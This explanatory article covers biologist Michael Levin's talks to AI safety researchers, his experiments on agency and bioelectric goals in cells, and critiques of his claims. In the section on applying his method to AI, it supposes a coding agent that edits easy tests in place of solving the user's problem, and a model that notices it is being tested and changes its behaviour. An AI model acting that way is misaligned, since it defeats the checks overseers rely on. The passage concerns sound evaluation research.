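# Michael Levin's talks to AI safety researchers: detecting agency, scaling goals and aligning parts within wholes

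## Who Levin is, what PIBBSS is, and which talks are on record

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells build and repair bodies. He argues that groups of cells do this by pursuing goals. On 13 July 2022 he spoke to the summer research fellowship of PIBBSS, an organisation that brings in researchers who study natural intelligence to work on the risks of AI. The talk was titled "Intelligence Beyond the Brain: morphogenesis as an example of the scaling of basal cognition", and Levin Lab's *Presentations* page lists its length as 1 hour 53 minutes. Morphogenesis is the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body, and basal cognition means simple forms of sensing, memory and problem-solving in systems without brains. Three strands of Levin's work bear on AI risk: how to tell whether a system is an agent, how small goals grow into large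 ones, and how parts come to serve a whole.

Levin has degrees in computer science and biology. According to his profile by ACM, the computing society, his laboratory applies behavioural and computer science to the collective intelligence of cells. Its practical aims are mostly medical (birth defects, regeneration, cancer), but they also include small living robots and new forms of AI. He directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts, according to the speaker list of the AGI Conference (2025). By 2022 he had already addressed technical audiences. He spoke at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in December 2018, and in 2020 he gave a keynote to artificial life researchers titled "Why don't (today's) Robots get Cancer?"

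### PIBBSS and its bet on other fields

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. In a review of its first fellowship, PIBBSS said it aims to study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence and use them to build safe and aligned AI. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend or would endorse.

AI safety researchers had reason to consult a biologist because in 2022 nobody could run experiments on AI systems far more capable than those of the day. Scientists did know a lot about other things that adapt, recover from damage and behave as if they had aims, such as embryos, brains and economies, and careful analogies might let researchers apply some of that knowledge to AI. The organisers called this a bet and warned about ways natural systems and AI designs may differ.

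The twelve-week fellowship accepted 20 of 121 applicants, including about five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three biologists. The fellows worked with 14 mentors. Six had almost no exposure to AI risk before the fellowship, and ten more knew of the subject but not its technical discussions. So if the fellows made up most of Levin's audience, he was speaking largely to scientists and philosophers who had come to alignment recently.

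The fellowship's results matter for anyone weighing Levin's ideas, because a biological idea can be correct without giving AI engineers anything to work on. The organisers judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress. Projects on the concepts behind agency and complex systems did best, because their questions resemble ones that scientists and philosophers already ask. Projects on "prosaic" alignment, the alignment of current kinds of machine learning systems, were the hardest. Carrying an insight from evolutionary theory into deep learning, for instance, failed because of a poor understanding of where the two correspond. The prosaic projects that did well tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning. This is the organisers' own assessment, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering to a programme founded on such transfers.

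Talks took place roughly every two weeks, partly to test whether alignment researchers and other scientists could usefully talk to each other. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, spoke on shard theory, an account of how training can instil many situation-dependent drives in a learner. Simon DeDeo, who works outside the field, spoke on the theory of explanations. A later PIBBSS announcement lists more past speakers, including Steve Byrnes on the safety of brain-like AI and Josh Bongard, a collaborator of Levin's, on hybrid agents that combine biology and engineering.

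The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but still calls its fellowship PIBBSS. By mid-2026 the fellowship had more than 73 alumni, according to PIBBSS. It had a London cohort that summer and planned to start its first Cape Town cohort in November.

### What the 2022 talk was about

The laboratory's entry for the talk has no transcript. PIBBSS posts recordings only when the speakers agree, and the nearest match among Levin's published lectures, *At the intersection of AI & developmental biology*, lasts little more than an hour, too short to be the same session. Any account of what he told the fellows is therefore a reconstruction from the title, the organisers' brief descriptions and his other work of that year, none of which include the fellows' questions.

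In their review of the fellowship, the organisers wrote that Levin spoke "on hierarchical agency in biological systems", that is, on agents that consist of smaller agents. In the later announcement, they said the same talk presented morphogenesis as intelligent problem-solving and built towards a framework of basal cognition. The two descriptions are broadly compatible, because if a group of cells solves problems, and each cell also solves problems of its own, then a body is an agent with agents inside it.

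His calendar for 2022 lists some of his other talks. In February he lectured in Brussels on TAME, his framework for comparing minds by experiment, however they are made. Three days later he gave a talk on bodies that develop under unusual conditions. In its abstract, *Structural and functional plasticity without genetic change*, Levin (2022) argues that cells adjust when an embryo's surroundings or internal make-up are disturbed. He adds that the reliability of normal development hides this ability, because embryos almost always come out right and so seem to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

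In *Cell intelligence in physiological and morphological spaces*, an abstract from May 2022, two months before the PIBBSS talk, Levin (2022) writes that life was solving problems long before brains appeared. The "spaces" in which it did so include anatomical space, the set of all possible body shapes. A developing or healing body moves through this space from one shape to another, and Levin claims that the cells find their way to a particular shape.

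The salamander is a standard illustration, and it appears in the chapter list of Thoughtforms Life's *Scaling intelligence in biology, artificial life, and beyond*, a recording of a 2025 talk. A salamander that loses a limb grows another. A cut at the wrist requires much less new tissue than a cut at the shoulder, yet both end in a normal limb, and then growth stops. Levin describes this as homeostasis in which the tissue's set point (the state that the system acts to restore) is a shape. A thermostat corrects itself in the same way. It measures the temperature, compares it with its set point, switches the heating on or off, and measures again.

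Anyone can find a thermostat's set point and change it, but a sceptic may argue that local chemical rules could stop tissue growth in the right place without any target, much as water stops at the bottom of a valley without aiming for it. To answer that, Levin needs to show where the target is and what happens when someone changes it.

His candidate is the bioelectric network. Nearly every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane and controls it with ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms in and out. Many cells also connect directly to their neighbours, so a voltage change in one can spread to the next. Nerve cells use this machinery at high speed, while other tissues use it slowly, and in those tissues the pattern of voltages across many cells can influence how they grow and what they become. The May 2022 abstract describes electrical signals in cell networks as the same medium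 that the human mind uses. Because the signals pass between cells, a network can in principle hold information about the whole organ that no single cell holds.

A year later, Levin (2023) called this "cognitive glue" in *Bioelectric networks*. He points out that every person began as a single quiescent egg cell, which most people would describe as chemistry and physics, and gradually became a being with hopes and plans. There was no obvious moment when a mind switched on. He concludes that all intelligence is collective intelligence, and that a person's goals and memories belong to the whole and not to its cells. The phrase "scaling of basal cognition" in the PIBBSS title probably refers to this. In Thoughtforms Life's *1 hour TAME talk*, an undated lecture, Levin says that bioelectricity scales basal cognition into a collective intelligence.

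Many people find this vocabulary excessive. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* page includes the objection that it is a category error to attribute cognition to anything but animals with brains. Another question on the page is whether Levin's method is just ordinary bottom-up control, since he speaks of communicating with tissues instead of micromanaging them, yet his tools act on ion channels, which are single molecules. At a retreat near Prague later that summer, the fellows practised working through scientific disagreements. One example, a version of the first objection, was whether representations play a qualitatively different role in human and in cellular cognition. The gradual growth of an egg into an adult does not settle this question, because a gradual change can still end in a difference of kind.

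### Later talks, by audience

Levin's laboratory lists 29 talks by him for 2025 alone, and the list omits his appearance at AGI-25, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Across all the years listed, PIBBSS is the only host that is plainly an AI alignment organisation, so the claim that Levin addresses "AI safety researchers" is based mainly on one afternoon in 2022.

A June 2024 conversation with Benjamin Lyons, who studies the economics of collective intelligence, and the software engineer David Bloomin is the closest thing to a second such talk. The notes to Thoughtforms Life's *Economics, deep learning, and basal cognition* describe it as a discussion of markets, alignment and learning among many agents. Bloomin is a founder of Softmax, a start-up with an unconventional approach to alignment, and another founder, Adam Goldstein, did research in Levin's laboratory.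 Levin says rather little, and the conversation is mainly of interest for what two people outside biology had made of his ideas.

The other AI audiences were general. Levin described the listeners at *Beyond the brain*, a 2023 workshop talk, as computer scientists and neuroscientists interested in AI, consciousness and the brain. At Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, he gave *Scaling Intelligence in Biology, Artificial Life, and Beyond*, described in its notes as a very rapid review of how intelligence scales in unconventional materials. AGI-25 was closer to safety, since the AGI Conference listed the cognitive and ethical guidance of emerging systems among its themes, but it is a meeting for people who want to build general intelligence. His talk there, *Biological and Technological Information Processing*, compared living things with computers and drew implications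 for AI. In 2026 he addressed an invitational summit called Superintelligence for Humanity, and then a Santa Fe Institute conference on symbiosis in the age of machine intelligence.

| Date | Subject | Setting | Audience | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2022 | Morphogenesis and basal cognition | PIBBSS fellowship | Alignment researchers and newcomers to the field | 1 h 53 min |
| 14 February 2023 | Biology as inspiration for AI | AAAI conference workshop, Washington | General AI | 1 h 4 min |
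| June 2024 | Economics, deep learning and basal cognition | Conversation with Lyons and Bloomin | Alternative approaches to alignment | about 45 min |
| 23 April 2025 | Scaling of intelligence | Google X | General AI | 24 min |
| 2025 | Biological and technological information processing | AGI-25, Iceland | General AI | about 35 min |
| 18 May 2026 | Diverse consciousnesses and multi-scale minds | Superintelligence for Humanity summit | General AI | over 1 h |
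| 17 September 2026 | Relations between life and machines | Santa Fe Institute conference | General AI | 21 min |

The dates matter because Levin's views have changed. By 2026 he was writing about motives that enter a system from a source other than its design or history. The surviving descriptions of the PIBBSS talk give no sign that he presented this idea to the fellows.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

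Levin uses "alignment" in a biological sense, to mean that many components act towards one outcome for the whole. The Google X talk has a section on the "anatomical alignment problem", which has nothing to do with making software obey people. An early embryo is a mass of cells, each able to do many things, and on Levin's account they form one embryo because they all work towards the same body. He has kept to this usage in *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, a 2026 preprint with Lyons and Léo Pio-Lopez that appears on the Levin Lab's publications list. A virtual governor is an objective of the whole system that exists only in the signals and relationships that coordinate the parts.

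Levin also uses "alignment" in its AI sense. In his 2026 essay *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, he doubts that anyone can align AI to "human values", because societies disagree about what a good life is, and some reject even individual agency and free inquiry. He denies that this makes him a relativist. He argues that every proposal for alignment reflects some cultural position, and that its supporters should state which preferences they have picked. That is a fair challenge to anyone who writes as if humanity had a single set of wishes. It applies less to the narrower technical problem, since a developer who knows exactly what she wants from a system still has to get the system to pursue it. On that problem, Levin makes a different and more contentious argument, that even simple systems may have motivations that their makers neither put there nor know how to set.

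In the 2024 conversation Bloomin distinguished between a group aligning on action, on belief and on value. Lyons had compared an economy to traffic, in which drivers avoid collisions by signalling clearly where they mean to go. Bloomin replied that on a narrow road some cars get through and others have to wait, and clear signals do not determine which. Drivers can share an accurate picture of the road and still want incompatible things. He added that the three kinds of alignment depend on one another, because people learn about what they care about, and their knowledge can change their values.

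Cells in a healthy body come close to agreement on all three, which is why the comparison attracts people who work on AI. But the agreement is only among cells of the same body. The excellent cooperation among a wolf's cells doesn't make the wolf safe for sheep.

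## How Levin proposes to detect agency

People need to know whether a system has goals before they can ask whether those goals agree with their own. Levin thinks experiments have to settle this, because no definition can. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), which came out less than four months before the PIBBSS talk, he treats calling a system an agent as a hypothesis that people will predict and change its behaviour more efficiently with tools that assume it pursues goals.

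The idea is a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something's behavior by supposing that it has beliefs and aims. Thermodynamics is enough to explain how a thermos keeps soup hot and lemonade cold, and supposing that the thermos knows which to do doesn't help anyone build a better one. But Newton's laws are not enough to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go, so an observer also needs to find out what the mouse is looking for. Levin accepts that such estimates are relative to an observer, since a scientist with better tools may get further with a different assumption.

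Levin ranks systems by what he calls persuadability, meaning the kind of intervention that changes their behaviour most efficiently. Changing a clock's behaviour requires rebuilding its parts. A thermostat needs only a new set point, which someone can choose without understanding the wiring. Animals learn from reward and punishment, and people respond to reasons. At each step, the person making the change needs to know less about the mechanism because the system makes more of the change itself. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. He did not expect scientists to produce that behaviour by controlling the bird's neurons within the lifetime of anyone now alive, yet trainers can produce it without knowing how pigeon brains work.

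Flatworms are his best evidence that a tissue can belong on the same step as a thermostat. His laboratory briefly altered the voltage pattern across the worms' bodies with drugs that act on ion channels or on the connections between cells. When the researchers then cut up the worms, pieces grew into worms with two heads. This happened again in later rounds of cutting, with no further treatment and no change to the genome. A sceptic can say that the drugs moved a chemical system from one stable state to another. Levin could accept that description, since he regards simple self-correcting circuits as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, the smallest thing that counts as goal-directed.

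### Reaching the same end by different means

The test comes from the psychologist William James, who looked for "fixed ends with varying means". Two magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it and stay there, but Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, finds a way round it, even if that first takes him further from her.

To apply this, an experimenter proposes a space of possible states and one that the system may be seeking, then blocks the usual route and watches what the system does. The space can be anatomical. A tadpole becomes a frog partly by moving its eyes, nostrils and jaws to new positions. Levin and his colleagues made tadpoles with these organs in the wrong places, and most still became largely normal frogs. The organs did not simply travel a fixed distance in a fixed direction. They took unusual paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped at about the right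 positions.

That rules out a fixed sequence of movements. A sceptic can still appeal to local chemical rules, as with the salamander's limb, and Levin's account also needs some such mechanism. He defends speaking of goals on the grounds that assuming them led his group to try an experiment that a believer in fixed sequences would have had little reason to try.

### Tadpoles with eyes on their tails

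In 2013 Levin and Douglas Blackiston, then a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, tested whether tadpoles could see without the usual nerve connection from the eyes to the brain. They grafted eye tissue from donor embryos onto the rear of other frog embryos, where it grew into eyes, and removed the recipients' own eyes. They put the tadpoles in dishes lit with red and blue light, and a computer gave a mild shock to any tadpole that swam into the red. According to Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without Connection to Brain* (2013), just over 19 per cent of the tadpoles whose grafted eyes had grown nerves to the spine learned to avoid the red light, although none of the grafts had sent a nerve to the brain. Tadpoles that had no eyes or received no shocks did not learn to avoid it.

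That percentage leaves out most of the animals. Live Science's *Whoa! Mutant Tadpoles Sprout Eyeballs on Their Tails* reports that six of the 134 tadpoles learned, which is fewer than one in twenty. About half the grafts grew no nerves, and about a quarter grew nerves towards the gut.

In *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017) tried to improve on this with zolmitriptan, a migraine drug that made some grafted eyes grow many more nerves. Each tadpole went through six rounds, each consisting of 20 minutes of training with shocks in red light, 90 minutes of rest and a five-minute test without shocks. During training the researchers swapped the colours every five minutes so that no tadpole could succeed by staying still. They counted a tadpole as having learned if it spent an average of no more than 30 per cent of its time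 in red light over the last three tests. In a separate experiment they put tadpoles above a screen with a rotating pattern of triangles and recorded which ones swam in the direction it turned.

| Tadpoles | Learned to avoid red | Followed the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal eyes | 76% | 80% |
| Blind, no graft | 5% | 38% |
| Blind, untreated graft | 11% | 32% |
| Blind, graft with drug-induced nerve growth | 33% (8 of 24) | 57% |

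The 11 per cent result for tadpoles with untreated grafts was not significantly better than the result for blind tadpoles. The last row includes only animals in which the drug produced the extra nerves, as it did in 40 per cent of those treated.

In the 2022 framework paper, Levin writes that tadpoles with eyes on their tails are "still readily able to perform visual learning tasks". "Readily" is too strong, because most of them failed, even with the drug. The result is still surprising, since frogs never evolved to use eyes on their tails, yet a few animals did so, apparently by way of the spinal cord. Nobody knows how the brain recognises signals from these eyes as visual. Levin has suggested that the signals might carry some equivalent of the header that identifies the kind of data in a computer's data packet, but this hypothesis would have to be tested.

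The experiment measures how flexible a brain is. It cannot show that the James test detects agency in unfamiliar places, because nobody doubted that a tadpole tries to avoid shocks.

### Sorting algorithms with damaged parts

Sorting algorithms are short programs, taught early in computer science, that put a list of numbers in order. Normally a single controller has access to the whole list and moves the numbers. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) instead gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of the sorting rule. The list stands for a body, in which organs have to end up in the right order from head to tail.

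They adapted three standard methods. In bubble sort, a number swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. In insertion sort, a number moves left past a larger neighbour, but only when everything to its left is already in order. In selection sort, a number takes the leftmost place if the number there is larger, and otherwise checks the next place along.

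Then they damaged some of the numbers in the list. In some runs, the damaged numbers could no longer start a swap, although others could still move them. In other runs, the damaged numbers could not move at all. The distributed versions left fewer errors than the traditional ones under both kinds of damage. With three immovable numbers, distributed selection sort finished with an average of 2.9 errors and distributed bubble sort with 5.4.

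None of the rules covers damaged neighbours or checks whether a swap has worked. Yet the lists sometimes became less ordered for a while before becoming more ordered. Levin and his co-authors call this delayed gratification, and they score it by dividing the gain after a dip by the size of the dip. Because random movement also sometimes reduces order, they checked whether the score rose with the amount of damage. In the distributed versions, the average score over 100 runs rose from 0.24 with no damaged numbers to 0.37 with three for bubble sort, and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort had no clear trend. The traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort also backtracked more when damaged, so the effect does not depend on each number controlling its own moves.

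Whether a sorting method backtracks depends on how order is measured. The study's measure compares each number with its neighbour. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, one neighbouring pair (4 and 1) is in the wrong order. Bubble sort swaps that pair to produce 3, 1, 4, 2, which has two such pairs, so the list appears to have got worse. Counting every pair, whether or not the numbers are neighbours, gives four in the wrong order before the swap and three after it. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always reduces this count by exactly one. By that measure, distributed bubble sort and insertion sort, the two methods whose backtracking increased with damage, never backtrack, whereas Romeo's detour takes him away from Juliet on any ordinary map.

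The study's other main finding came from lists that mixed two sorting methods, assigned to the numbers at random. Neither method included a way to detect which method a neighbouring number used. Numbers with the same method nevertheless clustered partway through the sort, then separated as the list approached its final order. The clustering score, which reflects how often neighbours share a method, started and finished at 0.5. As a control, the researchers ran lists in which the numbers had two different labels but all used the same method.

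| Mix | Peak clustering | Peak in the control | How far through the sort it peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

The controls also rise above 0.5, presumably because any fluctuating score has a peak. The effect is therefore the difference between the two columns of scores, which ranges from 0.04 to 0.12.

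Zhang and colleagues also sorted lists with repeated numbers, ten each of the values from 1 to 10. Since two fives can stand in either order, sorting no longer forces the clusters apart, and in both mixes that included selection sort the clusters lasted to the end. The researchers think this may be because of speed. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps, against roughly 2,450 for bubble sort and 2,480 for insertion sort, so its numbers reach their places early and the slower ones fill in around them. The table fits that explanation, because the gap is smallest for the two methods that run at nearly the same speed. Zhang and colleagues write that "there is no magic here" and that everything that happened followed from the rules.

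### Measuring a search against chance

Two experimenters may disagree about whether a detour counts as a new means to the same end. In 2025 Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed a number that would make such judgements easier to compare. The researcher first specifies a problem space: the states that the system can be in, the moves open to it, the moves that are physically impossible, the standard that makes one state better than another, and how far ahead the system looks. The measure then compares the expected cost of reaching the goal by random moves with the cost to the actual system:

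K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

A K of 0 means no better than chance, and each additional unit means a search ten times as efficient.

The simplest case is an amoeba travelling 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, towards a chemical signal. An amoeba wandering at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by that rate gives a travel time of 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds. Random wandering therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. A different standard formula for random walks would halve the time for random wandering and lower K by 0.3, which hardly matters.

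The baseline matters far more in their second case. Barium chloride destroys a flatworm's head, and over about five weeks the worm grows a new one that tolerates the chemical, with changes in the activity of about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of those genes, which gives a K of about 21. They call this assumption very conservative. But if tolerance requires a combination of only five, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, K drops below 9, so this one assumption changes the result by about twelve orders of magnitude. They do warn that K is only as reliable as its model of blind search.

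A stone falling down a well also reaches the bottom sooner than one moving at random. So a high K cannot establish that something is an agent, although K can measure how efficient a search is if there are other reasons to call it a search.

### The charge of over-attribution

Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss several more exact versions of the complaint that Levin's vocabulary is excessive. Fred Adams argues that words such as "memory" and "decision" change their meaning when people apply them to cells. He holds that cognition proper needs states that represent something in a particular way and can be mistaken. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that a flatworm with one head can carry the voltage pattern for two, so the pattern represents a body that the worm does not have but would build if cut. Carrie Figdor objects that the field ignores evolutionary history when it finds the same function in unrelated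 organisms. They answer that a mental term, as they use it, is a claim about which methods of interaction work, and that new discoveries have to justify it. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning in single-celled organisms and found that some results did not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin have less to say in reply to this. They agree that such experiments are difficult, but remain optimistic.

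Levin also challenges Morgan's Canon, the rule scientists usually follow that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. He points out that underestimating a system also does harm, because people then fail to try methods that would have worked. This is a fair point about regenerative medicine. However, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* concludes that there is no such thing as anthropomorphism, apart from "very rare trivial cases" in which someone credits a simple system with human-level thought. Now that chatbots write fluently in the first person, that mistake is no longer rare or trivial.

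Another problem is saying which thing is the agent. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 2*, an undated conversation, McShea, who studies evolution at Duke University, raises the case of Mount St. Helens. The eruption left bare rock, plants moved in, and an ecosystem formed again. McShea says ecologists see no agent, only plants growing out of rock, and he asks Levin to locate one. Levin points to the first cells that become active when seeds germinate, and treats them as a collective intelligence. He makes no claim about how intelligent they are, because someone would have to test that.

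McShea is not satisfied, because an embryo has guidance from its mother packed into the egg, while cleared ground has nothing comparable to steer plants towards a forest. Levin replies that much of the pattern comes from wherever the laws of mathematics come from, as the intricate shape of a fractal does. Babcock, a philosopher of science, thinks that a physicalist could accept mathematical truths without believing in a separate realm. But Levin's reply doesn't answer McShea's question about what steers the plants, because mathematics holds equally everywhere, including where no forest grows.

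Levin gives a more useful answer later in the same conversation. He suggests that organisms inherit general skills for situations they have never faced, and compares these skills to a rule from robotics: when in doubt, make the move that leaves the most options open. An experimenter could check whether a seedling follows that rule. This would still leave open whether the whole collection of plants is an agent, and the experimenter must decide whose route to block before running the James test.

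### What a language model's text reveals

Levin cites the sorting study to support his claim that even simple systems have motivations of their own, but the claim goes far beyond what the results require. In *Diverse intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Levin (2025) calls the claim an "unconventional idea". He applies it to language models in his essay on alignment. He suggests that a model's sentences may imitate an inner observer with goals, while the system as a whole has a quite different kind of mind that nobody has tried to identify. He locates a machine's real mind in what it does despite its design, rather than in what its algorithm or chance makes it do.

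Taken literally, subtracting the algorithm and chance leaves nothing to find, because a program's code, inputs and any random numbers together determine everything it does. The clustering of the numbers followed from their rules. "Despite the algorithm" can therefore mean only that the designer did not expect the result. Levin's reply, which he gave to McShea in another form, is that human beings run on the laws of chemistry, which do not look impressive either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that following rules excludes having goals, but it gives no reason to think that the goals come from outside the rules, in a program or in a person.

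The weaker claim still matters because the training developers choose may give a model tendencies that nobody intended or looked for. Alignment researchers already worry about this for other reasons. Levin adds the warning that a model's own account of its aims may be the wrong place to look for such tendencies.

His framework fits awkwardly with that warning. Levin ranks systems by the most efficient way to change their behaviour. For a language model that is often a written request with reasons, which would put it on the top step with human beings. Yet when McShea asked whether anyone was close to building something on the level of a pig, Levin guessed that most or all existing machines were somewhere between a rock and a mosquito. He could say that persuasion reaches only the surface that produces the text. But that would undermine his original idea that the most efficient form of control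 indicates what kind of agent a system is.

McShea's own argument against attributing motives to language models is that they never refuse a task simply because they don't feel like it. Levin said he would bet that McShea is right, but that researchers may not have asked in the right way. Refusals are weak evidence in either direction, because developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model could learn to produce a bored refusal just as it learns to produce a polite one.

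### Applying the method to an AI system

The James test avoids this difficulty because it relies on actions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a coding agent is trying to solve the user's problem or to pass the automatic tests. In ordinary use, both goals would produce much the same behaviour. She could make the problem unsolvable, leave the tests easy to edit, and see which goal the agent pursues by new means. She would need to vary the obstacle, in case the agent had learned only one trick, and run the same trials on a version without the training she suspects produced the goal. The sorting experiments with repeated numbers suggest that she could also leave part of a task unspecified and look for regularities in how the agent fills the gap.

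The method doesn't specify which goals she should test for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clustering was the only unexpected behaviour they looked for in their mixed lists, and that there may be others. She would also have to decide whether the agent is the trained network, a single conversation, or the network together with its tools and stored notes. To calculate K, she would need to choose random letters, random words or random actions as the baseline, and the result would vary enormously with her choice.

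Levin developed these tests on subjects such as flatworms, which will not work out that they are being tested and change their behavior. The framework has no control for the possibility that a language model will do this.

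## How small goals become large ones

Once an experiment has shown that a system pursues a goal, Levin asks how large its goals can be. He measures this by the system's cognitive light cone, a concept he introduced in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019). In physics, an event's light cone contains the events it can affect or be affected by. A system's cognitive light cone is set by the largest goal it can represent and pursue, judged by how far the goal extends in space and time. The goal can be as simple as a thermostat's set point, so the system need not know it has one.

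The size of a system's goals is different from how far it can sense or act. A radio telescope picks up signals from other galaxies but regulates nothing there. Ancient bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, though no bacterium was working towards an oxygen-rich planet. Levin's 2019 definition of the cone blurred this difference, because it drew the boundary around the most distant events that a system can measure and tries to regulate. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, base the cone more firmly on the goal. In their example, a bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, longer than she will live.

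### From a cell's acidity to a salamander's limb

A cell that becomes too acidic pumps out hydrogen ions until its acidity is back in the normal range. Its goal is a single number, applies to a space a few hundredths of a millimetre across, and takes minutes to reach. When the salamander regrows a leg, the goal is an arrangement of bone, muscle and skin that is centimetres long and takes weeks to restore. This larger goal includes properties, such as the length of the leg, that no single cell has.

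Levin often cites a 1956 experiment in which a tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly turned into a limb. The cells at the tip of the tail became fingers, although they were uninjured. Pezzulo and Levin conclude that a goal of the whole body directed those cells. A sceptic could again explain the change by local chemical signals.

### How connected cells come to share a goal

Levin's explanation starts with a cell that corrects errors in its own chemistry. If evolution adds chemical steps between sensing and acting, the cell's response lags behind events, and the lag works as a short memory. A bacterium uses such a memory to find food by comparing current conditions with those a moment ago.

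Then cells connect through gap junctions, which are direct channels between neighbours. These channels give a cell deep in a tissue information about events many cells away, sometimes before those events affect it.

A signal that comes through a gap junction doesn't show which cell it came from, so a cell responds to its neighbour's past much as it would to its own. Stress also spreads between cells. A cell in the wrong place passes some of its stress to its neighbours, and they change until the stress falls. Each cell is only reducing its own stress, but together they correct the larger structure. Levin therefore sees no need to explain a body by altruism among its cells, since he regards them as just as selfish as free-living cells but with a larger self to look after.

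The connected cells can also store a pattern. Some ion channels open or close according to the voltage, which creates feedback. This lets a network settle into one of several stable states and stay there after the signal has gone. The network's set point can be a relationship between distant cells, such as a difference in voltage between the front and the back of a worm. No single cell can hold that difference, because each has only its own voltage. Levin adds that the sharing has to be partial, because cells that shared everything would all become alike.

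### Flatworms with two heads

This explains how a tissue could hold a large goal. The best evidence that one does comes from the two-headed flatworms that Durant, Morokuma and colleagues studied in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017). They cut the heads and tails off worms and soaked the middle pieces for about two days in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions and washes out of the tissue within a day. Untreated pieces of this size always grow one head. Of the nearly 600 treated pieces, 25 per cent grew two heads, 72 per cent grew into worms that looked normal, and the few others had no eyes.

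The researchers then cut the regrown worms again. They put some pieces in plain water and others in a second drug that makes the inside of cells more negative.

| Worms cut again | Treatment | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | All grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Solvent without the voltage drug | 102 | All grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Voltage drug | 102 | 34% grew one head |
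| Normal-looking | Plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking | Voltage drug | 100 | 1% grew two heads |

The first treatment had affected the normal-looking worms too. Their anatomy, stem cells and the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails were normal. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the worms that later grew two heads had tails with an electrical state like a head's, at least near the surface. The worms that the voltage drug returned to one head stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting.

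The results are good evidence for a stored set point because the voltage drug could switch some worms back and the change lasted. Octanol acts on the connections between cells and does not set their voltage directly. But the review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes an experiment in which a drug that changed the voltage itself also produced two-headed worms.

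It is less clear that anyone has rewritten the goal. In his 2023 article on cognitive glue, Levin describes the circuit as re-set to read "2". This fits the two-headed worms, which always regrew two heads, but not the normal-looking ones, whose pieces had about a one in four chance of growing a second head each time the worms were cut. That was true even of neighbouring pieces from the same worm. Durant and colleagues suggest that octanol breaks down a memory that normally keeps chance out of regeneration. The treatment would then be closer to damaging a goal than to writing one, and some of the damaged tissue would settle into another stable state. Voltage is also only one of the controls, since silencing beta-catenin, a gene that helps determine which end becomes the head, also produces two-headed worms.

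### Cancer as a shrinking goal

Levin describes cancer as the reverse process. A cell that loses its electrical connections no longer receives the signals that tied it to the organ, and its goal shrinks to its own survival and reproduction. It treats the rest of the body as its environment. Its time horizon also shrinks, from decades of maintaining an organ to perhaps a year of growth that may kill both the host and the tumour.

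If this is right, changing cells' electrical state should prevent some tumours even when the cells carry a cancer-causing mutation. Chernet, Adams and colleagues tested this in frog embryos in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (2016). They injected single cells with genetic instructions for a mutant form of the human cancer protein KRAS, which causes tumour-like growths, and for a protein that makes the inside of the cell more negative under light. After 24 hours of flashing light, 32 per cent fewer embryos developed growths than with the same injection and no light treatment. A different light-sensitive protein, which moves ions in another way, reduced the number by 31 per cent, so voltage is the likely cause. When the light treatment started after growths had formed, 31 per cent more embryos lost them than without it.

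The claim about disconnection is less well supported. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) injected the cells with a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions. In all five embryos they checked, the dye had spread from the growths into the surrounding tissue, so the growths were still connected. Blocking gap junctions lowered the incidence of growths by 5.8 to 15.8 per cent, with the largest drop when the block was on the opposite side of the embryo from the cancer gene. Extra junctions outside the growths raised the incidence by 6.4 to 11.4 per cent. If disconnection caused these growths, both results should have been the opposite. The article also cites evidence for Levin's view, including a 25-fold increase in liver tumours in mice that lack one gap-junction protein. The effect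 of connection evidently varies with the tissue and the tumour, but Pezzulo and Levin still describe cancer in general as cells disconnecting from the network.

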